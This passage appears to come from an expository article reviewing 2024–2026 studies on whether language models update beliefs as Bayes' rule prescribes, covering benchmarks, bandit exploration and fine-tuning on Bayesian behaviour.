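The models' original training left an inconsistency that a little fine-tuning could greatly reduce, which counts against a broad reading of premise 2. The inconsistency probably remained because training text rarely contains long lists of random answers to one question, so the drift barely increased the original training loss. The fine-tuning loss penalizes inconsistency directly, but its target is the model's own later forecast, so a model could achieve a low loss by being consistently wrong.

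### Updating beliefs

Several studies from 2026 compare how language models revise their beliefs with what Bayes' rule prescribes. Filbry (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, finds that the models generally violate Bayes' rule when updating on evidence in the prompt. With modern reasoning and the ability to run code, they do far better and can closely approximate even posteriors that have no exact formula. If a model writes a program that applies Bayes' rule, the two together update as a Bayesian would, even if the model's direct forecasts violate the rule. Such a result supports premise 3 for the combined system but not for the network alone.

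*BayesBench* (Jiang and Efroni, 2026) tested seven models with 3 to 70 billion weights by giving them evidence about a hidden quantity over several turns of a conversation. Larger models were better at inferring the quantity, and their updates occasionally matched the Bayesian posterior. But these gains did not reliably improve their forecasts of outcomes that depended on the quantity. Premise 3 requires the model to use its belief as well as hold it, so accurate answers about the hidden quantity are not enough to satisfy it.

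*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) compares the beliefs that models state during games with hidden information to beliefs decoded from their internal activations. In the early rounds, the internal beliefs followed Bayes' rule much more closely than the stated ones did, but the updating deteriorated as the games went on.

The measure here is the correlation between actual and Bayesian updates, which doesn't detect updates that are all too large or too small by the same factor. A model that always updated half as much as it should would have a perfect correlation. The updates also became smaller over time, which may explain part of the decline in correlation, because random errors of a given size lower the correlation more when the updates are small.

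In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026), the beliefs of large models correlated moderately with Bayesian posteriors, but departed from Bayes' rule even when the prompt asked for Bayesian updating. The large models could also imitate several non-Bayesian ways of updating when the prompt gave the formula. This makes sense for systems trained to predict text by many different people, but it means how a model updates depends partly on the role it is given.

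### Exploring and learning from a Bayesian

A good choice can depend on how uncertain each forecast is, as well as on the forecasts themselves. In a bandit problem, a player repeatedly chooses among slot machines with unknown payout rates. Suppose one machine has paid out 50 times in 100 tries and another is untried. With a uniform prior, the forecast chance of a win is 50% for both. A win would raise the forecast to 50.5% for the first machine and 67% for the second, so the player would learn more from trying the second.

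In 2024 Akshay Krishnamurthy and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 on such problems. Only GPT-4 explored satisfactorily, and only when it reasoned step by step and was given a summary of each machine's past results. Poor exploration alone doesn't rule out a Bayesian, since a suitable prior can justify never trying a machine again. The effect of the summary is stronger evidence against one. The summary contained nothing that the model couldn't have worked out from the full history, so a Bayesian who knew that the payout rates were constant would have made the same choices without it.

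Jayasekera and colleagues estimate the missing uncertainty from outside the model by adding hypothetical examples to the input and measuring how much more certain the model's forecast becomes. The method assumes exchangeable forecasts, so they average over shuffled orders of the examples. They report that the estimates help in bandit problems.

Researchers have also trained language models on examples of Bayesian behaviour. Falck and colleagues fine-tuned the smaller GPT-3 on 10,000 sequences of coin flips, with θ drawn from a uniform prior. The fine-tuned model came closer to satisfying the martingale property but still failed some checks. In 2025 Linlu Qiu and colleagues trained models to copy the guesses of a Bayesian assistant that recommends flights while learning a user's preferences. Models trained this way did better than models trained on the correct recommendations, even though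 the assistant's early guesses were often wrong, and the improvement carried over to hotels and online shopping.

The flight task of Tsvilodub and colleagues is similar, and the title of their paper points to a limit of such training. If a model misjudges what a choice reveals about the user, learning to apply Bayes' rule won't correct the error. Such fine-tuning also rewards the model for imitating a Bayesian, so its success is evidence that language models can learn this behaviour, but not that ordinary training leads to it.
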